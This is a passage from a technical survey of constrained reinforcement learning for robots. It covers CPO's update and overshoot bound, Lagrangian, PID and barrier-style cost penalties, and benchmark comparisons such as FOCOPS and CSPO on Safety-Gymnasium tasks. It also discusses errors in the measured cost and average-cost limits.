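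There is also no practical way to find ε, because it is a maximum over all states, including ones the robot has never visited, and depends on the policy that the update will produce. A designer therefore can't calculate beforehand how much margin to leave.

The bound shows that the excess shrinks to zero as the trust region shrinks, and that it doesn't accumulate across updates. The right-hand side starts from the limit b rather than the old policy's cost, so one bad update doesn't loosen the bound for the next, as long as the trust region still contains a policy that meets the surrogate constraint. Actual violations should usually be much smaller than in the worst case, where every error points the same way.

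Achiam and colleagues describe an update that would never exceed the limit. It adds the error term to the surrogate cost, so that a policy further from the current one needs a larger margin. They rejected it because the steps would be too small to learn from, so CPO lacks this strict guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a policy with 1 unit of cost to spare could move by a KL divergence of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ if its surrogate cost stayed the same, which is one twenty-thousandth of the usual trust region.

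### The update that the computer solves

Even the exact update is too hard to compute for a neural network, so CPO solves a simpler version. Let θ be the network's weights and x the change in them. CPO replaces the two surrogates with straight-line approximations, using their gradients g for reward and h for cost. It replaces the average KL divergence with a quadratic, because both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the current policy. The problem becomes

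$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+h^{\top}x\le 0,\quad \tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta,$$

where z = J_{c,γ}(π) − b is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit (negative if it meets the limit), and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence.

The problem has thousands of unknowns, but its dual has only two. They are a weight λ on the trust region and a weight ν on cost, and the best step is

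$$x=\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu h).$$

With a single cost limit, a formula gives both weights directly. CPO calculates ν from scratch at every update, so the weight does not depend on earlier updates.

A made-up policy with two weights shows how this works. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (40, 30), the cost gradient is (50, 0), the current cost is 149 and the limit is 152.

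Without the limit, the best step would be (0.08, 0.06), which would raise the reward by 5 and the cost by 4, to 153. The limit allows the first weight to rise by at most 3/50 = 0.06. CPO therefore takes the step (0.06, 0.08), which has the same length, raises the reward by 4.8 and brings the predicted cost to 152. The dual weights are λ = 375 and ν = 0.35. If the current cost were below 147, no step of length 0.1 could reach the limit, so ν would be zero.

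H⁻¹ is hard to compute for a real robot because H is so large. A HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,700 parameters, so H has more than 32 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹h by multiplying H by a short series of vectors, without inverting H. In their comparison of safe algorithms in *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran the conjugate gradient method for 15 iterations with a damping coefficient of 0.1. Damping adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H to keep the calculation stable.

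The last stage is a backtracking line search. CPO recalculates the surrogates and the KL divergence on the batch for the proposed step, without the linear and quadratic approximations. If the step fails a test, CPO shortens it and tries again. Belouadah and colleagues allowed 15 attempts. If all fail, implementations normally keep the old policy.

### Recovery from a violation

A policy can exceed the limit from the start or because an earlier update went wrong. The ordinary update can often correct this. Suppose the current cost in the example is 155. The step (−0.06, 0.08) is within the trust region, brings the predicted cost back to 152 and leaves the reward unchanged.

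If the current cost is 160, even the longest step in the best direction reduces it only to 155. No step satisfies both constraints, so CPO drops the reward from the problem and reduces cost as fast as the trust region permits:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{h^{\top}H^{-1}h}}\;H^{-1}h.$$

Here that step is (−0.1, 0). It reduces the reward by 4 and leaves the policy still over the limit, so CPO needs another update to get back under it. CPO runs a line search after the recovery step too. The overshoot bound does not apply in this case because it assumes that the update meets the surrogate constraint.

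### Errors in the practical algorithm

The practical algorithm has several sources of error that the proof leaves out. The largest is probably sampling. CPO estimates the current cost from one batch, and Belouadah and colleagues used 20,000 steps per batch, or only 20 full-length episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of their mean would be about 4.5, which is large compared with the limit of 25.

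CPO also estimates the advantages. It trains one neural network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, then combines their predictions with the observed rewards and costs. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much weight later observations get. Achiam and colleagues used 0.95 for reward. For cost, they had to reduce it to 0.5 on the ant and humanoid robots, because a value of 1 made the cost gradient far too large and led to unsafe steps. The steps were probably unsafe because a small step back seems sufficient when the estimated gradient is too steep.

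The other errors come from the approximations. The linear approximations ignore curvature in the surrogates, and the quadratic approximation is close to the KL divergence only for small steps. The conjugate gradient method stops before it reaches the exact solution, and damping slightly changes the linear system it solves.

The line search catches many of the approximation errors because it checks the proposed step against the full surrogates. It can't catch sampling errors, since it uses the same batch, or account for the new policy visiting different states. A step can therefore pass every check and still produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

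### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues originally used two tasks, Circle and Gather, neither of which had a speed limit. They used three robots: a point mass that moves around a plane, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. They tested all three in Circle, but only the point mass and the ant in Gather. In Circle, the robot received a reward for running around a large circle and a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip narrower than the circle. The best safe path runs back and forth along two sides of the strip. In Gather, the robot received a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and a cost of 1 for each bomb.

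| Task | Cost limit | Steps per batch | Maximum episode length | Training seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50,000 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 100,000 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 50,000 | 15 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500 | 10 |

All runs used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with unconstrained TRPO, which broke the limits, and with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region. Like CPO, the primal-dual method puts a weight on cost, but it adjusts the weight gradually, raising it after a violation and lowering it when the policy is within the limit.

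CPO approximately enforced the limit on every task, and on the two point-mass tasks it kept the cost almost exactly at the limit. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, its cost spiked at around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the weight on cost had not yet risen enough. On the point-mass tasks, starting with a weight of 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

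With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the ants in Ant-Circle ran up enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 they never learned to earn any reward. This is a strong argument for having the algorithm find the weight, at least on this task.

The main results are harder to interpret because, on every task except Point-Gather, CPO constrained an enlarged cost, and the main learning curves show that cost instead of the true one. The enlarged cost adds the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon (within 20 steps for the ant and humanoid). In a separate comparison on the true cost, this addition generally improved adherence to the limit, and CPO came close to the limit even without it.

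The overshoot bound is too loose to explain this success. With γ = 0.995, it allows an excess of about 5,600ε, or 563 if ε is 0.1, but the true discounted cost on Ant-Circle can never exceed 200, or 400 for the enlarged cost. CPO kept close to a limit of 10 because its estimates were good enough, and large batches must have helped. An Ant-Circle batch contained at least 200 episodes, compared with 20 full-length episodes in the 2026 setup.

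### CPO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have found CPO less reliable. Milosevic and colleagues (ICML 2025) trained ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Four were velocity tasks and four were navigation tasks, in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs costs in unsafe states. The average cost of CPO's final policies across the eight tasks exceeded the limit.

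They blame the method's noisy cost advantages and the fact that the limit has no effect on an update until the policy is already close to it, as with the made-up policy above with a cost below 147. The policy then moves straight towards the limit, overshoots, recovers and repeats the cycle.

C-TRPO (Constrained TRPO) changes the measure of distance so that the trust region shrinks in the direction of higher cost as the policy nears the cost limit. After a violation, it also keeps reducing the cost until it falls to 80% of the limit, instead of stopping at the limit. Adding this recovery rule to CPO made CPO safer too, but its total violations over training were still higher than those of C-TRPO without the rule. This suggests that the change to the trust region accounts for much of the improvement.

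Belouadah and colleagues tested CPO, C-TRPO and their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. CSPO gradually adjusts a weight on cost and adds a correction after a violation. The figures below are interquartile means over five seeds for the last 100 rounds of training, with 95% confidence intervals for cost.

| Task | CPO cost | C-TRPO cost | CSPO cost | CPO reward | CSPO reward |
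| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarButton | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 23.4 ± 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 24.0 ± 0.4 | 26.67 | 27.11 |
| PointButton | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 0.3 | 7.02 | 10.15 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 24.8 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 0.4 | 22.58 | 23.79 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on three of the four tasks, by 8% to 33%, and the intervals for those three exclude the limit. Purely random errors would put the cost below the limit about as often as above it, so the excess has a systematic cause. A plausible cause is that each update picks the step that looks best on a noisy batch, which favours steps whose cost the batch underestimates.

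C-TRPO also exceeded the limit on three tasks, and on three it had a higher cost than CPO. These results are hard to reconcile with those of C-TRPO's inventors, although they averaged over a different mix of tasks. Each group was comparing its own algorithm with rivals, and Belouadah and colleagues chose one of CSPO's settings separately for navigation and velocity tasks. The CPO result is more convincing because both groups found that CPO tends to end up over the limit.

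A harder test is to change the robot or the task during training. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, with a coffee mug in the way. The cost at each step was the tilt of the mug in degrees. Over five seeds, CPO succeeded 85% of the time and PPO 89%. CPO's total cost was about 69,000 and PPO's about 112,000, but the standard deviations were larger than these means, so the difference is uncertain. Two other safe algorithms had lower costs but succeeded only 12% and 1% of the time.

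CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and jumped again when that change recurred. Both jumps happened because the environment changed while the policy stayed the same, so the overshoot bound, which compares two policies in the same environment, doesn't apply to them. CPO could respond only after collecting a batch of high-cost trajectories.

Coursey and colleagues also removed and restored the legs of HalfCheetah and Ant during training. CPO learned to control each body quickly but retained less than PPO. When HalfCheetah returned to a body it had already learned to control, CPO had lost 59% of the range between its initial and final rewards, compared with 24% for PPO. For Ant, the losses were 30% and 2%.

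The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured but more complex to implement than PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a weight on cost during training. Belouadah and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simpler methods matched or beat trust-region methods such as CPO.

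## Multipliers and penalties driven by the measured cost

CPO recomputes its weight on cost at every update. Most of the simpler competing methods maintain a single weight throughout training and adjust it after each batch according to the cost just measured. They avoid CPO's matrix calculations and separate recovery step, but their weight lags behind the current policy because it reflects the cost of earlier ones. Much of the research since 2020 has tried to shorten that delay.

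### The Lagrangian method

The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, ν. It turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\ge 0}\;\; J(\pi)-\nu\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the minimum over ν is minus infinity, so that policy can't be the answer. If it meets the limit, ν = 0 attains the minimum and only the reward counts. No algorithm can solve this exactly for a neural network, so in practice two small steps alternate. The first changes the policy to increase J − νJ_c. The second moves the multiplier by a fraction α of the measured excess:

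$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\alpha(\hat J_c-b)\big).$$

PPO-Lagrangian takes the policy step with PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian takes it with TRPO. Zhang and colleagues credit both to 2019 papers by Yinlam Chow, Alex Ray and their co-authors. (Their own appendix prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward the robot for cost. Anyone coding from it should use a minus.)

When the robot can only walk or run, even a perfectly tuned multiplier that hovers around the correct weight of 1 pushes its policy alternately towards always running and always walking. The average cost over training can match the limit even though no single policy's cost does.

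### Lag, overshoot and the PID remedy

A hypothetical robot with a limit of 25 violations per episode illustrates the delay. Each policy update changes the cost by 10 × (1 − ν), so the cost rises by 10 when ν is 0 and stays the same when ν is 1. The robot starts at the limit with ν = 0 and α = 0.05. The last two columns show the same robot with a second term in the weight.

| Update | Cost, multiplier only | ν | Cost, with proportional term | Weight |
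| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.50 | 35.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 1.25 | 35.0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 1.88 | 30.0 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 28.8 | 2.06 | 25.0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 1.72 | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 1.02 | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 0.30 | 23.8 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 17.7 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 0.14 | 25.6 | 1.00 |

With the multiplier ν alone, the cost reaches 35 before ν begins to change. ν then grows as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks at update 5, when the violation is nearly over. This drives the cost down to 10.8, and the robot gives up reward unnecessarily. By update 9, ν is back to zero and the cycle begins again. A smaller α doesn't help. With α = 0.02, the cost peaks at about 47.

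The remedy is a PID controller, a tool from control engineering. It adds up a proportional term based on the current error, an integral term that accumulates past errors, and a derivative term based on how fast the error is changing. The ordinary multiplier is the integral term alone. Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied the full controller to the multiplier in 2020. The right-hand columns of the table show the result of adding only a proportional term, 0.05 times the current excess. The cost then peaks at 35 and settles close to 25. A derivative term can act even earlier. If the cost had just risen from 15 to 25, a derivative gain of 0.05 would give a weight of 0.5 at the first update, before any violation.

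Belouadah and colleagues measured how long methods take to get back under the cost limit after a violation, over 500 rounds of training on Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian took 26.3 rounds on average and the PID version took 9.3. PID was faster on four of the five robots, the exception being Swimmer. But it did not reduce the total number of violations, which was 118 on HalfCheetah against 110 for PPO-Lagrangian. These must be counts of rounds, since 110 separate violations of 26 rounds each would not fit into 500. The result makes sense for a method that holds the cost close to the limit, because the cost then crosses it often but briefly.

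### FOCOPS

FOCOPS adjusts its multiplier by the same rule but derives the policy update in another way. It starts from CPO's trust-region problem and solves it over all possible policies, including those that no network can represent. This makes the problem much easier, because the surrogate reward and cost are linear in the probabilities π′(a|s) and the KL divergence is convex. Let λ be the weight on the trust region and ν the weight on cost. The problem then splits into a separate one for each state:

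$$\max_{\pi'}\;\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\Big[A(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives the best policy in closed form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where Z(s) is the normalising constant. Actions that bring more reward than usual become more likely, and actions that cost more than usual become less likely.

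For example, suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose a hard or a soft push. The reward and cost advantages are both +1.5 for the hard push and both −1.5 for the soft push, and λ is 1.5. With ν = 0, the best policy pushes hard 88% of the time. The probability of a hard push stays at 50% with ν = 1 and drops to 12% with ν = 2.

The second stage projects π* back onto the network. FOCOPS looks for weights θ that minimise the KL divergence from π_θ to π*, averaged over the states that the current policy visited. In each state this divergence is

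$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi)[s]-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\big(A(s,a)-\nu A_c(s,a)\big)\Big]+\log Z(s).$$

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so the algorithm never has to calculate Z. The other terms require only recorded actions and ordinary gradient descent. FOCOPS ignores any state in which the new policy has already moved further than δ = 0.02, and stops the update when the average divergence passes δ. In the example with ν = 0, the best policy lies at a divergence of 0.33, about 16 times δ, so these limits would let the network take only a small step towards it.

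The theory also prescribes how to find λ and ν, but that calculation does need Z. Zhang and colleagues instead fix λ at 1.5 and move ν along the slope of the dual problem, which is

$$(1-\gamma)(b-J_c(\pi))-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[A_c(s,a)].$$

The paper prints the reward advantage here, evidently by mistake. It sets the second term to zero, on the grounds that π* is close to π and that cost advantages average to zero under π. This leaves the ordinary multiplier rule, with α = 0.01 and ν kept between 0 and 2.

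FOCOPS drops the term for the predicted change in cost. Without it, ν can respond only to violations that have already happened, so FOCOPS has the same lag as PPO-Lagrangian. CPO's worst-case bound on overshoot also applies to FOCOPS, but only for the exact π*, with the exact λ and ν, starting from a policy that meets the limit, so it doesn't cover the practical algorithm.

### The 2020 speed-limit comparison

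Zhang and colleagues tested four algorithms on six bodies with ten training seeds each. Each cell gives the total reward, then the discounted cost.

| Body (limit) | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant (103.12) | 1,291 / 98.8 | 1,586 / 107.8 | 1,406 / 100.3 | 1,830 / 102.8 |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,141 / 151.5 | 1,622 / 164.9 | 1,471 / 150.1 | 1,612 / 152.4 |
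| Hopper (82.75) | 1,434 / 81.3 | 750 / 87.6 | 1,167 / 80.4 | 1,953 / 81.8 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 471 / 18.9 | 4,062 / 19.2 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 4,530 / 18.6 |
| Swimmer (24.52) | 29.7 / 24.7 | 21.2 / 28.6 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 31.9 / 25.3 |
| Walker2d (81.89) | 2,074 / 81.7 | 1,153 / 80.8 | 1,040 / 78.1 | 2,486 / 81.3 |

FOCOPS had the highest reward on five of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian's reward was 9 points higher, but its cost of 164.93 was 8.5% over the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer, and in all four cases the 95% confidence interval for its cost excludes the limit.

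FOCOPS's mean cost was slightly over the limit on two simulated robots, at 152.36 ± 1.55 on HalfCheetah and 25.29 ± 1.49 on Swimmer. Both intervals include the limit, so the excess could be due to chance. CPO's mean cost was below the limit on every robot. A reader who requires a mean below the limit would choose CPO for HalfCheetah, where it averaged 150.05, and accept about 9% less reward than with FOCOPS. On Swimmer, CPO was the only one of the four algorithms whose mean cost was below the limit.

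Batch size alone doesn't explain FOCOPS's lead over CPO. All four algorithms used batches of 2,048 steps, or about two full-length episodes, which puts CPO at a disadvantage because its original experiments used at least 50,000. But the same paper also has two Circle tasks with batches of 50,000, and FOCOPS's lead was larger on those. On Ant-Circle, with a cost limit of 50, FOCOPS earned 966 at a cost of 49.9, while CPO earned 391 at 50.0.

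FOCOPS was also fairly easy to tune. Removing the upper bound on ν reduced performance by an average of 0.3%, and other values of λ reduced it by 7.4%. One likely reason is that the code divides the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so a given ν has much the same effect on a slow Swimmer as on a fast HalfCheetah.

### Penalties that start below the limit

While the multiplier is zero, the policy gets no signal that its cost is approaching the limit. Two methods from 2025 replace the multiplier with a fixed function of the measured cost that takes effect before the cost reaches the limit.

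Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IP3O (Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization). Let x be the surrogate cost minus the limit. IP3O adds η times the following penalty to PPO's loss:

$$\mathrm{CELU}(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0,\\ \kappa\,(e^{x/\kappa}-1) & x<0.\end{cases}$$

The slope is constant above the limit, so cost has a weight of η = 20 there, and the weight shrinks smoothly below the limit. On the velocity tasks κ was 0.5, so the weight was 2.7 at one unit below the limit, 0.37 at two units and almost zero at five.

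Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that this loss has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. That can't be right if η is larger. Suppose one more unit of cost improves the reward term by 1, so the correct multiplier is 1. The loss is then lowest where 20e^{x/0.5} = 1, about 1.5 units below the limit, while the solution to the constrained problem is at the limit. This small safety margin is harmless and probably useful.

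Yang's group places the penalty on a logarithmic barrier instead. In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, the penalty at a distance |x| below the limit is −(1/τ) log |x|, which continues as a straight line once |x| falls to 1/τ². The weight on cost is therefore 1/(τ|x|), up to a maximum of τ. With their default τ of 20, the weight is 0.005 at ten units below the limit, 0.05 at one unit and 20 at the limit itself. A bonus for cost-reducing behaviour near the limit supplements the barrier. (The method's initials, PCPO, also belong to Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm from 2020.)

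The barrier method was tested on four velocity tasks with six seeds. The cost limits were half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO robot and allowed between 250 and 465 violations per episode. The barrier method earned the most reward on all four tasks and stayed 4% to 6% below each limit. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, it earned 3,747 ± 167 at a cost of 432 ± 16, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 3,303 ± 1,634 at 515 ± 294. The barrier method's much narrower intervals are the most impressive part of the result, since they mean that almost every run ended with similar reward and cost.

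The theory behind it is weaker. Yang and colleagues argue that the gap between the barrier method's total violations and the higher totals of Lagrangian methods keeps growing during training. Their proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves per update, then treats the gap between the bounds as a gap between the actual costs, but a method with a higher lower bound doesn't necessarily have a lower cost.

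### Scaling the correction to the slope

CSPO (2026) keeps the multiplier and adds an immediate correction while the policy is over the limit. Let g be the excess and ∇g its gradient with respect to the network's weights. To first order, the shortest change in the weights that brings the cost back to the limit is

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

With an excess of 10, this step has length 2 if the gradient has length 5, but only 0.2 if the gradient has length 50. On a steep slope a small step is enough, and a larger one would overshoot. CSPO builds this into the loss as a quadratic penalty, so the total weight on cost becomes

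$$\nu+\frac{\beta\,\max(g,0)}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where β is the fraction of the excess to remove. The added term works rather like the proportional term of a PID controller, except that it adapts to the slope and vanishes when the policy meets the limit. It therefore leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods in OmniSafe, using 10 million steps, five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the four methods that differ mainly in how they weight cost. APPO (Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a quadratic penalty but does not scale it by slope. Each cell lists reward, cost and the average number of rounds needed to recover from a violation.

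| Body | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | APPO | CSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 / 14.0 | 3,190 / 25.3 / 8.9 | 2,961 / 24.5 / 4.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 / 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 / 9.7 | 6,417 / 26.4 / 6.5 | 6,093 / 25.3 / 4.2 | 6,497 / 18.0 / 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 / 24.6 / 26.3 | 2,798 / 24.2 / 9.3 | 1,771 / 23.1 / 3.2 | 2,008 / 15.5 / 8.2 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 / 20.7 | 1,579 / 21.4 / 9.5 | 1,230 / 23.6 / 3.0 | 1,692 / 7.1 / 2.3 |
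| Swimmer | 64 / 30.5 / 8.7 | 67 / 24.7 / 12.8 | 75 / 2.6 / 5.2 | 91 / 4.8 / 4.4 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every body. But APPO recovered even faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, so on those bodies the quick recovery seems to come from having an immediate penalty rather than from scaling it. The benefit of scaling is in the reward, which was higher for CSPO than for APPO on all five bodies, although several of the intervals overlap.

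CSPO did less well on HalfCheetah, where it earned a reward of 2,008 ± 416, compared with 2,871 ± 74 for FOCOPS at a cost of 20.3. PID, C-TRPO and a method called EPO also earned more than CSPO while staying within the cost limit. CSPO's cost was 15.5, well below the limit.

### Where the rankings agree

All four groups found that FOCOPS earns a lot on HalfCheetah. They disagree about whether it keeps to the limit:

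- In the original 2020 test it ended almost exactly at the limit.
- Belouadah's group measured a cost of 20.3 against a limit of 25.
- Yang's group measured 519 ± 188 against a limit of 450.
- Hazra and colleagues report that it earned more than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but struggled to find a policy within the limit.

On Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian did far worse than FOCOPS in the 2020 test but earned more reward in the 2026 test. Its reward in 2020 was 471, against 4,530 for FOCOPS. In 2026 it was 6,415, against 5,296 for FOCOPS, whose cost was slightly over the limit. Between the two tests, the cost changed from discounted speed to a count of violations, and the batch grew from 2,048 to 20,000 steps. Either change could have caused the reversal, so neither result is strong evidence about the algorithms in general.

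The new penalty methods can't be ranked against each other. On HalfCheetah, the barrier method earned a reward of 3,747 and CSPO earned 2,008, but the barrier method allowed its robot to break the speed threshold on 45% of its steps, while CSPO allowed 2.5%. IP3O used the same limit as CSPO, 25, but its results are reported only as curves, from runs of 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the length of CSPO's. Differences in task version are less of a concern here, because Yang's group names version 1 and CSPO's Hopper reward of 1,692 is too high for version 0.

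### Errors in the measured cost

Every one of these methods reacts to an estimate, and the form of the reaction determines what an error does.

A plain multiplier is fairly robust to random noise. Suppose the discounted cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. With two episodes per batch, the mean has a standard error of about 7, so with FOCOPS's α of 0.01, noise changes ν by about 0.07 at each update. Over 50 updates, independent errors would add up to about 0.5, a quarter of the range that FOCOPS allows for ν. In practice some of this error cancels, because a multiplier that is too high soon lowers the cost, which brings the multiplier back down.

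Bias in the measured cost doesn't cancel out over updates, because the multiplier stops moving when the measured cost equals the limit, whatever the true cost is. If the measurement is always 10% too low, a limit of 25 produces a true cost of 27.8. An incomplete episode at the end of a batch can introduce this kind of bias. Suppose a batch of 2,048 steps holds two full episodes of 1,000 steps and a fragment of 48 steps. If each full episode has 30 violations and the fragment has one, code that counts the fragment as an episode gets a mean of 20.3 and lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

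Steep penalties behave differently because noise has far more effect on one side of the limit than on the other. If an IP3O policy's true cost is two units below the limit, a perfect measurement would give the cost a weight of 0.37. With a standard error of 4.5, about a third of the batches would show a violation and trigger the full weight of 20, making the average weight about 7. This pushes the policy well below the limit even though it was already within it. The same effect may explain why the barrier method settled 4% to 6% below its limits, since its weight is tiny until the cost is within a fraction of a unit of the limit. Large weights also magnify errors in the cost advantages, so at a weight of 20, those errors count twenty times as much as equal errors in the reward advantages.

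More episodes per update is the obvious cure, and Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many would give a guarantee. Their method, a safe gradient flow, calculates a weight u from the current estimates at every update, much as CPO does. It then moves the policy by

$$-\frac{h}{1+u}\big(\nabla V_0+u\nabla V_1\big),$$

where h is a step size, V₀ is the negative of the expected reward and V₁ is the expected cost minus the limit. A larger u therefore means a smaller step for reward and a larger one for reducing cost. With enough episodes, a policy that meets the limit leads to another that meets it, with whatever probability the designer chooses.

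The guarantee requires many episodes per update. If the cost of a step is at most B, the variance of the estimated cost from N episodes is at most σ²/N, where σ is close to B/(1 − γ) for long episodes. For a violation count with γ = 0.99, σ is about 100. Mestres and colleagues varied the number of episodes per update from 10 to 400 in a navigation task. On the speed task, the same increase would reduce the largest possible standard error from 32 to 5. Their probability bound would require about 2,400 episodes to put the estimate within 5 of the true cost with 95% probability. These are worst-case figures, and real episodes vary less. But the gradients must also be estimated accurately, and the number of episodes needed for that grows at least in proportion to the number of network weights, which is in the thousands even for a small policy. The robots in this field therefore can't collect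 enough episodes for the guarantee to apply.

### Discounted predictions, episodic limits

Extra episodes don't help if the algorithm predicts the wrong quantity. Most benchmarks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode, while the advantages that guide the policy come from discounted sums over an infinite horizon. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, built a simple task in which an agent moves along a line and the cost depends on its position. The usual method predicted the change in episodic cost with a relative error above 1, so predicting no change would have been more accurate.

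For example, suppose an update makes a running robot slower by 1 metre per second for the first 100 steps and faster by 0.5 for the other 900. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of speeds falls by 45, but the plain sum rises by 350. A multiplier makes this worse, because it rises with the measured episodic cost and pushes the policy further towards the change that raised the cost. Most updates that slow a robot down reduce both sums, so this should be rare, but no choice of α would fix it.

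Dai and colleagues avoid discounting by differentiating the episodic cost directly, step by step through the simulated physics. After a small change x in the network's weights θ, the predicted cost is J_c(θ) + xᵀ∇J_c(θ), and the error grows only with the square of x's length. The method requires a simulator that supplies derivatives, or a learned model of one. They built their own test tasks for this purpose.

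## Constrained policy optimisation with an average cost

A speed limit for a robot that is supposed to keep running should apply equally throughout the run. A discounted limit gives later steps less weight, so a slow start can offset fast running later. Under a discounted limit equivalent to a speed of 2 metres per second, a HalfCheetah could stand still for about 175 steps at γ = 0.99 and then run at 11.5 metres per second forever. Moving γ closer to 1 only lengthens the wait, to about 1,750 steps at γ = 0.999.

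The alternative is to limit the average cost itself. Zhang and Ross adapted CPO to do this, which required replacing its violation bound, changing what its critics learn, and handling falls.

### Why the discounted bound breaks down

CPO's proof lets the discounted cost exceed its limit by up to √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this into a statement about cost per step:

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J_{c,\gamma}(\pi')-b\big)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

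If b grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so that it always represents the same speed, the left side approaches the excess in average cost as γ approaches 1. The right side grows without bound because ε converges to a finite value. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess over a speed limit of 2 is 1.4 at γ = 0.99, 14 at 0.999 and 141 at 0.9999. Zhang and Ross prove that the reward guarantees of CPO and TRPO become useless in the same way.

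The robot's actual speed does not grow without limit, so the problem is in the bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) represents the number of steps over which a changed action can affect where the robot goes, and the proof relies on discounting alone to end this effect. In a real system, the effect usually fades without discounting. A robot that stumbles slightly may be back in its normal gait a second later, whatever γ is. A bound for the average cost has to include a measure of how quickly the effect fades.

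### Comparing actions by their excess cost

One odd action doesn't change the long-run average cost if the robot then returns to its usual policy. As *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains, actions therefore have to be compared by how much the cost they incur along the way exceeds the average. The bias function V̄_c(s), the average-cost version of the V introduced earlier, adds up that excess.

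The bias is the discounted value minus its large constant part. With γ = 0.99, the robot that moves at speeds 0 and 1 before settling at 2 has a discounted cost of 197.01, while a steady speed of 2 would cost 200. The difference of −2.99 is already close to the bias of −3.

The average-cost advantage of an action is then

$$\bar A_c^{\pi}(s,a)=c(s,a)-\rho_c(\pi)+\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V_c^{\pi}(s')\big]-\bar V_c^{\pi}(s),$$

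where s′ is the next state. Averaging it over the new policy's states and actions gives an exact identity:

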